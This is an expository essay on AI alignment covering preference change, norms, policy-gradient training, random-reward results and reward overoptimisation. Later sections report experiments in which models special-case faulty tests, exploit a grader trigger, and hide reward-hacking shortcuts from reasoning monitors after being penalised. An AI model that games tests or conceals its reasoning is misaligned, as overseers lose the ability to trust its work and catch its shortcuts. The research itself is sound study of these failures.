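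Some cases are easier. If two companies supply the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, almost everyone would agree that this is a mistake. In harder cases, no answer may be better than a wrong one, particularly for an assistant that can ask its user what to do.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Other economists assume that people have a consistent ranking, hidden by their mistakes. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose arranging options so that people choose what is best for them by their own judgement. They say that people often make decisions they wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In their main example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is at the front, so the manager might put the fruit there.

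*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* tests this idea with a thought experiment. Joe chooses cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. The question is whether he would choose the same food regardless of which was at the front if he had perfect reasoning, memory and willpower, and all available information, but were otherwise unchanged.

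He would know exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he would still have to decide how much each matters to him. Perhaps no amount of reasoning would settle this. If so, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front, and there is no hidden ranking of cake and fruit for the manager to discover.

*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) questions this critique and distinguishes Hausman's view from that of the behavioural economists. According to his critics, he replies that we can often work out what matters to Joe without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is good evidence that he prefers the fruit.

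Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regrets depend on the circumstances as much as his choices do. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he wishes he had eaten less cake. But he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too strict with himself. If he had been hungry in the cafeteria and could afford only the fruit, he might have regretted that too. Asking Joe which of these moods represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on his mood at the time.

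This is a good reply if Joe's feelings are so evenly balanced. It shows that inconsistent choices alone are not evidence of a consistent underlying ranking. But we may still be able to identify some mistakes. If the smoker still wants to quit while she is craving a cigarette, her resolve doesn't change with her circumstances the way Joe's regrets do, and Hausman's method seems reasonable for her.

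*The Econ within or the Econ above* suggests another way to avoid the perfect reasoner, by treating rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes rather than as a process of correct reasoning. We could then call Joe's choice of cake a mistake if it fits badly with the rest of what he thinks and wants. But there is usually more than one way to make attitudes coherent. Joe could give up either the cake or his diet.

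Even if we knew that Joe would be better off with the fruit, we might still object to steering him towards it. Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that a nudge can reduce a person's control over his own choices in a way that rational persuasion does not. Joe might choose the fruit whether an assistant quietly lists it first or explains why he might prefer it, but only the explanation leaves the decision fully to him.

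### Preferences that the assistant can change

An assistant that talks to someone every day may change what she wants, intentionally or not. Carroll and colleagues model this formally by giving the person a "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her values, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can move her from one state to another. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions she might come to have.

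In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. A nudge leaves her energised for the next step, and doing nothing leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores each nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. If we treat each step as a day and start with Diana tired, three days give these totals:

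| What the trainer does | Total by tired Diana's scores | Total by energised Diana's scores | Total if each day is scored by Diana as she is that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never nudges | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always nudges | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The trainer should leave her alone if it goes by the scores she starts with, but should always nudge her if it goes by the scores she would end up with. Scoring each day as she experiences it also favours nudging, because the first nudge loses 100 but the next two gain 100 each.

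Nudging Diana may seem right because she will probably be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same scores. Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more of them. If we think the trainer may nudge Diana but the system shouldn't convert Bob, our reason must come from something the model leaves out, such as whether the influence works by deceiving the person.

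The daily totals also depend on assuming that different selves' scores are comparable. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so dividing all of energised Diana's scores by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged. But the total for always nudging over three days then falls from 100 to −80, and the trainer should leave her alone. The same is true over any longer period, because always nudging now totals 110 less than leaving her alone, however many days we count. To add up the scores, we need to know how strongly one self feels compared with the other, and we can't learn that from either self's preferences.

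Carroll and colleagues argue that including Diana's mood in the state and using one reward function that depends on it only hides the decision about which Diana counts. The most natural such function scores each day by her mood that day, which gives the last column of the table. If the state includes the whole history, a single reward function can express any answer about which Diana counts, but we would still have to decide which answer is right.

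Relying on a person's original preferences can lock her into them, even though it sounds safer. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues against holding people to their current values, since values often change through important experiences. It adds that people are likely to trust a well-aligned assistant more, which gives the assistant more influence over what they value.

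An assistant that follows a person's original preferences may still change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that acts on this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

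Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria and find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious criterion allows a policy only if every possible self would score it at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it would also prevent the trainer from ever nudging Diana, because her tired self would always object.

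They acknowledge that their examples are simple, and that the model cannot directly express what people think about how their preferences change. This omission is important. Diana might be happy for the trainer to remind her how good she felt after her last run, but not for it to lie about her health, even if both got her off the sofa. If we could ask her about this in advance, when she is neither exhausted nor fresh from a run, we would have a reason to allow some influence and forbid the rest. Her answer would still reflect only her view at that time, but it would at least address which kinds of influence she accepts.

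### Aligning assistants with norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that an assistant should follow the norms of its role, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. They think RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Developers typically ask raters which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy. A rater who finds an honest answer dull can still mark it as the better one. Her comparison is then evidence about what honesty or helpfulness requires rather than a report of what she wants.

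They suggest that a good assistant would admit that it is unsure about a person's values, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and refuse to harm other people. It would sometimes put a person's values ahead of her latest request, and it would let those values change without manipulating them. This fits the smoker fairly well. A good assistant might remind her of her resolve before ordering the cigarettes, which respects her request without treating it as the only thing that matters. But the description is too vague to determine what the assistant should do if she hears the reminder and repeats her order.

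Edelman and colleagues want richer descriptions of what people care about, which they call thick models of value. A preference ranking records that someone puts her health above her work, but not that she does so to be there for her children. An assistant that knew her reason could see that a treatment keeping her away from them for years might defeat her purpose. They also want these models to distinguish values from addictions and passing fads, and to represent the reasons people give each other when they disagree. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant establishes that the user cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

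Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that AI systems should do what is appropriate in each situation. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in customer service, even if the same person uses both. They doubt that a society needs shared goals. In their view, people who want different things can live together because they have ways of settling conflicts, including a shared sense of how to behave. Trying to align everyone's goals could lead one group to impose its values on the rest.

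In a later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) go further and try to explain behaviour without assuming that people start with preferences or maximise a reward. On their account, people act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and their tastes develop from experience and culture. Even the standards of rational choice, they argue, are norms of particular communities. If they are right, preferences are partly a product of norms, so it would be odd to treat preferences as the foundation of norms.

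### Justifying norms to the people they bind

Preferentists, who think that people's preferences are the proper target, have a good answer, which is that a community's having a norm doesn't show that anyone ought to follow it. The 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues concedes that norms can also keep bad behaviour in place, and the later one describes their content as largely arbitrary. If an assistant refuses a request because a norm forbids it, the user can reasonably ask why she should accept that norm. A preferentist will say that the reason must ultimately depend on what she and other people want. Culture shaped those wants, but it also shaped the norms, so its influence is no reason to favour norms over preferences.

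An example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish the two views. Most users might enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but we may think that the copyright holders should have a veto. One possible justification is that respect for other people requires us to take their claims seriously, whatever the majority wants. Another is that everyone would prefer a rule with a veto once they understood its advantages and disadvantages. Only the second justification appeals to preferences, and because those preferences must be informed, it faces the problems of deciding what counts as being informed.

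Harsanyi offered preferentists a more formal argument. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and share the same beliefs, and that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, so does the system. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The unanimity requirement is hard to reject, since it would be strange to insist on a norm that everyone would rather replace. But the other assumptions are open to doubt, because real people disagree about the facts and may have preferential gaps. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone who had an equal chance of being anybody would choose them. This is a claim about fairness that people's preferences alone don't establish.

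So a preferentist needs at least one norm, about how to weigh people against each other. Those who favour norms must explain why people should accept them. Acceptance alone is a poor test, because people with adaptive preferences sometimes accept rules that treat them badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for norms that people with different values could agree on for their mutual benefit. This approach takes account of what each person wants without maximising the total, and someone can accept a rule she doesn't like because she sees that others have a fair claim to it.

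The smoker also deserves an explanation if her assistant refuses to order cigarettes. "Assistants don't do that" would be a poor one. "You asked me on Sunday to refuse" would be much better, although it appeals to something she wanted.

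## Does the reward function cause the behaviour that training produces?

Suppose developers want an assistant to be frank with the founder about her weak business plan, and they write a reward function that gives a frank reply 1 and a flattering reply 0. They still have to train the assistant to be frank. Training changes the model a little at a time, using only the replies the model happens to write, rather than starting from the first section's formula for the best policy under a reward function. The result therefore depends on more than the reward function.

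### How a reward changes a policy

Developers usually train language models on rewards with policy gradient methods. The model writes a reply, a grader gives the reply a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more or less likely, in proportion to the reward.

This rule follows from trying to raise the average reward. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to an action a, and r(a) for the action's reward. The average reward is

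J = Σ π(a) × r(a)

where Σ means adding up over all possible actions. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so

∇J = Σ r(a) × ∇π(a)

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, which has far too many possible replies. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) × ∇log π(a), by the usual rule for differentiating a logarithm, so

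∇J = Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

This is an average over the actions that the policy itself takes, and we can estimate an average by sampling. The algorithm therefore samples an action and changes the weights by

step size × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

The last factor is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The reward only scales the step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. Rewards for actions the policy did not take do not affect the update.

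Now let p be the probability that the assistant gives the founder the frank reply. Suppose the model has a score for each of the two replies and turns the gap between them into a probability, with the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. When it writes the frank reply, the update pushes that reply's score up by 1 − p, and this happens with probability p. The flattering reply earns 0, so writing it changes nothing. The average push on the frank reply's score is

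p × (1 − p)

and the flattering reply's score falls by the same amount. The last column of the table counts the updates until the assistant is frank half the time, if the step size is 1 and every update equals the average.

| Probability of a frank reply at the start | Average push on its score | Updates until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | about 510 |
| Never sampled | 0 | never |

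The reward function is the same in every row, but it has almost no effect on a model that is hardly ever frank. Sampling several replies at once helps such a model only a little. In a group of 16, a reply with a probability of 10% appears at least once about 81% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a reply with a probability of 0.1%.

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the average update unchanged. Suppose the frank reply earns 11 and the flattering one earns 10, and the assistant is frank one time in ten. A frank reply pushes its own score up by 11 × 0.9 = 9.9. A flattering reply makes itself more likely, which pushes the frank reply's score down by 10 × 0.1 = 1. The average is 0.1 × 9.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, as before. In general, adding c to every reward adds c × Σ ∇π(a) to the gradient, and this is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. (As the earlier example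 of an agent walking to a goal showed, this doesn't hold for rewards at every step of a task that can go on for longer or shorter.)

So it makes no difference on average whether developers reward frankness or punish flattery. But the individual updates are now 9.9 and −1 instead of 0.9 and 0, so an estimate from a few samples is much less reliable. To reduce this noise, developers subtract an average from the rewards. A popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several replies to the same prompt and replaces each reward with

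(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every reply in the group earns the same reward, all of these numbers are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, notes that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes.

### Changing the reward function before and after training

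Once training is over, changing the reward function has no effect on the assistant until someone trains it again. But systems that use a scoring rule to choose their actions, such as a satnav planning a route or an assistant that sends the best of twenty drafts, respond to a new rule at once. If each draft has a 10% chance of being frank, at least one of the twenty will be frank 88% of the time. A rule that favours frankness will therefore make 88% of the assistant's replies frank, and a rule that favours flattery will make it flatter the founder practically every time.

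A reward function can cause the behaviour of an assistant that never consults it. On the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. To apply this test, we would train the same model on the same prompts with a different reward function. If the first assistant flatters and the second is frank, the change in reward function caused the difference, although neither assistant has access to its reward function.

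Woodward also distinguishes causes by how specific they are. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while each position of the dial brings in a different station. We can therefore ask whether a different reward function would change the assistant's behaviour, and whether the new behaviour would match the new rewards.

A trained model's behaviour sometimes matches what the reward function rewards very closely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a model was trained to solve arithmetic problems. With a correct grader, it solved 85.6% of them at the first attempt. With a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python", it solved 0.6%, because it had learned to produce the trigger instead of the answer.

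Two different reward functions can train exactly the same agent. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. A reward for reaching the end would have given the agent the same rewards, and so the same updates, throughout training, so using it instead would not have changed the agent. But changing the training levels did affect its behaviour, as the agent was less likely to ignore the coin when the researchers had put it in random places in a small share of them.

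### Training on random rewards

Training can improve a model even when the rewards have nothing to do with the task, which we wouldn't expect if the reward function directly controlled behaviour. In 2025 Shao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba built for mathematics. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program normally checks each answer against a key. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4.

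This is hard to explain from the update rule. A random reward has the same average for every reply, so, like a constant reward, it has no effect on average. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was a safeguard called clipping, which limits how much GRPO can raise a word's probability in one step. The limit is typically 20% of the current probability, so a word at 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many random updates, this might favour whatever the model already tends to write, including its better habits.

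Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Its accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping applied to at most 0.2% of the words in their runs, and they calculate that the main part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They found that clipping makes the model more certain of its usual replies, which helps only if those replies are right.

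Another explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

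Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent progress on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format. Without the official chat template, the untrained model already scored about as well as the trained one.

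Chen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the model's strength. If a model usually answers correctly, there are few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. They calculate how much of the push towards correct answers a group of replies loses, on average, when random rewards replace correct ones. With G replies, of which n are correct, the loss is

n × (G − n) / G

In a group of 16 replies, this loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct, so the size of the loss can't explain why strong models improve and weak ones do not. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model loses more through correct answers that go unrewarded, and less through wrong answers that earn a reward. But random rewards still give correct answers no net push on average, however many there are, so the calculation helps explain why training is steadier for strong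 models but not why their accuracy goes up.

In their experiments, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, although without clipping its training broke down around step 150. A smaller, weaker Qwen model that had probably seen the test did not improve in the same way, so seeing the test isn't enough to make random rewards work. It might still be necessary, because the original Llama and the stronger reasoning model both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

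### The same rewards and two different models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence on this question. They used newly generated arithmetic problems to test two snapshots of OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have released snapshots from throughout its training. The first was from the end of the initial training stage, which used mostly web pages, and the second was from shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to a smaller set of better, more task-focused material.

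The researchers collected replies from both snapshots and gave each reply a random reward. They then trained each snapshot 16 times on each set, so both learned from the same text with the same rewards. The earlier snapshot started at 2.5% accuracy and the later one at 13.5%.

| Replies in training | Snapshot trained | Average gain (percentage points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the earlier snapshot | Earlier | 0.6 | 9.5% |
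| From the earlier snapshot | Later | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| From the later snapshot | Earlier | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| From the later snapshot | Later | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more from both sets of replies. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this, because the same wrong answers earned rewards in both cases. Memorised answers can't explain it either, because the problems were new. Something about the later snapshot itself made it improve more.

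The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random strings of text but kept an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning. When they trained a third snapshot with random rewards, its score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, every score they recorded stayed between 14.5% and 23%. An instruction to do mathematics was therefore enough for some runs to make the model much better at it, even without a problem to solve or any information about which replies were good.

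These gains are erratic. When the snapshot from just after the switch wrote new replies as it trained, random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average, but only because four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve snapshots from this stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Part of the reason for the average gain may be that a model with an accuracy of 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain many more, so if random updates send it in different directions, a few large gains will outweigh all the losses. This would also fit Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards are unreliable on new problems.

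Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Swapping the answer key for another would not change the possible results of training or their probabilities. In Woodward's terms, random rewards are like a power switch. Training with them can make a difference compared with not training at all, but the model's improvement at arithmetic can't depend on what they reward.

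The same reward function can explain anywhere from almost none to almost all of the improvement during training, depending on the model. For Qwen on MATH-500, random rewards achieved nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, so the answer key seems to have added little. For the OLMo snapshot from the end of the first stage of training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random ones by 4.3, so nearly all the improvement depended on the key. At a much earlier point in OLMo's training, neither kind of reward raised accuracy by more than about half a point.

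The starting model may matter even more for an assistant's character than for its arithmetic. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini model seem to come from pretraining and from training on example answers. Reinforcement learning seems to contribute much less. The finding surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. But if the finding holds for the founder's assistant, choosing better example answers may do more to make the assistant frank than rewriting the reward function.

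### Correct rewards and a different prompt

Training can also teach a model to do something that the grader never rewarded. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with tests for its code, and one test for each problem was wrong. For example, a test might require a function that finds the smallest of three numbers to return 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model can pass such a test only by special-casing it, which means writing code that recognises the input and returns the answer the test expects.

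The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it special-cased them in 28% of its replies. They sampled ten replies to each problem, used another model to filter out special-casing, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 honest examples. They then removed the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples. This training has nearly the same effect as a policy gradient update with a reward of 1 for honest code and 0 for everything else, except that it makes each reply more likely after a different prompt from the one that produced it.

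After this training, the model special-cased significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained it on its honest replies with the instruction left in, it special-cased less often. Both versions used honest replies, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

The likely reason is that each reply included the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of the honest replies mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model noticed the error about the smallest number, considered writing a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. The instruction gave the model a reason to think about passing tests, so training without it taught the model to bring up the tests unprompted. That seems to have led to more special-casing, even though every example ended honestly.

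This explanation is plausible, but ariana_azarbal and colleagues did not test it by training a model on the code without the reasoning. The code might also carry some trace of the instruction that affects only GPT-4o-mini. Such a trace can't fully explain the result, because the same replies also made GPT-4o, a larger model, special-case more. They made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already special-cased often, do so less. But in every model tested, removing the instruction led to more special-casing than leaving it in.

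The researchers also report that training on the honest replies without the instruction produced nearly as much special-casing as training on replies that all special-cased. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the second kind of training kept the instruction, so it may have taught the model to special-case mainly when told to. They don't think their procedure explains why leading models cheat on tests, and they have tried it only on this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

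The result is good evidence that the reward function doesn't determine behaviour on its own, since the prompt changed the behaviour while the labels stayed the same. The labels were perfect only as judgements of the code, but the update made every word of the reply more likely, including the thoughts about how to pass the tests. The result doesn't show that rewards are unimportant, because a reward function that also took the reasoning into account would have selected different replies. Developers could penalise suspicious reasoning as well, but this can go wrong in another way.

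### A penalty on what a model writes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run with a penalty of this kind, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The grader could see the model's reasoning as well as its solution, so the model could get a lower reward for discussing a shortcut, a way to earn a high reward without doing the task properly.

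During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

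The comparison between the two runs is close to the test that Woodward's account requires. It suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less, which fits what the grader penalised. We can't say that the penalty also caused the 26% rise in apparent shortcuts, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote, and shortcuts may have become more common without the penalty too. This was also one small run, which Google did not use to build any of its products.

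The policy gradient update helps to explain the result, because it can only make a reply more likely if the model sometimes produces it. The model could avoid the penalty by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and it already left one shortcut in nine unmentioned. On a hard problem, an unmentioned shortcut may have been much easier to find than a proper solution, and it earned a high reward whenever the grader missed it.

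The penalty therefore changed the model's behaviour in a specific way, but not one that developers would want. It also made the remaining shortcuts harder to catch, because people who monitor a model often rely on its written reasoning.

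## Does a more accurate model of preferences make a better training signal?

In Google's training run, a shortcut earned a high reward whenever the grader missed it, and a more accurate grader would have missed fewer shortcuts. Making a reward model more accurate often does lead to better behaviour. But developers measure accuracy on replies that people have already compared, and training moves the policy towards replies that nobody has rated.

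In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this kind of problem objective mismatch. A reward model may match raters' choices more often, and a policy may earn higher scores from it, without the finished chatbot doing better on other tests. Reward models typically match raters' choices on at most 60% to 75% of the comparisons that developers hold back for testing.

### One wrong score in a hundred

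Suppose a chatbot has 100 possible replies to the founder with the weak business plan, all equally likely before training. Their true quality runs from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. The reward model scores 99 of them correctly. The worst reply, which invents a famous investor who loves the plan, has a true quality of 0 but gets a score of 2. The reward model still ranks 98% of random pairs correctly, because it is wrong only on the 99 of 4,950 pairs that include the worst reply.

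The first section's formula for the best policy gives these results, where b is the strength of the drift penalty:

| b | Share of answers that use the bad reply | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 69% | 1.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

With a correct score for the bad reply, the policy at b = 0.1 would have an average quality of about 0.89. A much cruder reward model that gave 1 to the better half of the replies and 0 to the rest would rank only 75% of pairs correctly (counting ties as coin flips), but the policy trained on it at b = 0.1 would still have an average quality of about 0.75.

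We can say in general when a small error is harmless. Let ε be the average size of the reward model's errors on the data. Suppose training finds the highest-scoring policy among those that make no reply more than C times as common as it is in the data. The average error under any such policy is at most C × ε. The trained policy scores at least as high as the truly best policy within the same limit, so the two errors together bound what we lose by training on the wrong scores:

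loss in true quality ≤ 2 × C × ε

In the example ε is 0.02, so a policy that at most doubles the frequency of any reply loses no more than 0.08. Without a limit on C, no value of ε above zero is small enough to guarantee a small loss. If the bad reply made up one in a million of the replies in the data, its wrong score would add only 0.000002 to the average error, but a policy that maximised the score would still give that reply every time. A language model can write far more replies than any dataset contains, so most possible replies are at least this rare.

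Rare comparisons can also mislead by chance. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case in which raters compare one pair of options only once. If the rater happens to pick the worse option, the reward function that best fits the data leads to a poor choice. A pessimistic method, which marks down options with little data, avoids the mistake as long as the data covers the good options well enough.

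### How true quality rises and falls

In the table, the average score keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker, while true quality rises a little and then collapses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n replies and keeping the one with the highest score. They checked the results with the gold model.

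With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these formulas:

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

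If a score were true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, picking replies with high scores would partly select for noise that happened to be positive. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would keep rising. A fall in quality requires a different pattern of noise, or scores that are systematically wrong on unusual replies.

These experiments compare one neural network with another, and the gold model is an imperfect guide to what people want. But the pattern has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

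Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

A set of comparisons provides information about only a limited number of replies. The best of several random draws from a bell curve beats the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. It also roughly doubles how far the policy can usefully drift. The theory unrealistically assumes that the quality of each reply is independent of the others, but the formula accounted for 97% to 99%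 of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

### Why a simplified reward is rarely safe

Developers might hope for a reward function that is wrong only in harmless ways. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom seems safe, because no set of cleaned rooms has a higher proxy total but a lower true total than another.

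This stops being true if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The proxy gives 1 to the first policy and 0.9 to the second, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are possible, an unhackable proxy must rank them exactly as the true reward function does, unless one of the two functions treats every policy as equally good.

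The simplest version of the proof uses a policy that both functions rank best, one that both rank worst, and weighted coin flips between the two. Under the proxy, any third policy is exactly as good as one of these flips, and the same holds under the true reward function. If the two flips had different weights, a flip with a weight in between would be better than the third policy under one function and worse under the other. So the weights must always match, which means both functions rank the policies in the same order.

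Language models sample their words at random, so the theorem is relevant to them, but it shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never make that change. The definition also counts cases where an agent with a low score does something very good. Skalse and colleagues remark that such cases are unlikely, giving the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the condition as clearly too restrictive. Still, developers who can't rely on having a safe proxy have to limit which policies training can reach or how hard it optimises.

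### Perfect rankings that train slowly

A reward model can also be too uninformative to train with, even if it ranks every reply correctly. Under the update rule in the previous section, the average push on a reply's score is

probability of the reply × (its reward − the average reward)

If all the likely replies earn nearly the same reward, each update changes the assistant very little. In the two-reply example, with rewards of 1 and 0, an assistant that was frank one time in ten needed 8 updates to become frank half the time. With rewards of 1 and 0.99, it would need more than 600, although the ranking is the same.

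Multiplying all the rewards by 100 makes the differences between them larger, so a fair comparison should put reward models on the same scale. But even then, most of the spread in a model's scores can come from replies that the policy hardly ever writes. If gibberish scores 0, flattery 0.99 and frankness 1, the scores are well spread out, but an assistant that never writes gibberish has only a difference of 0.01 to learn from.

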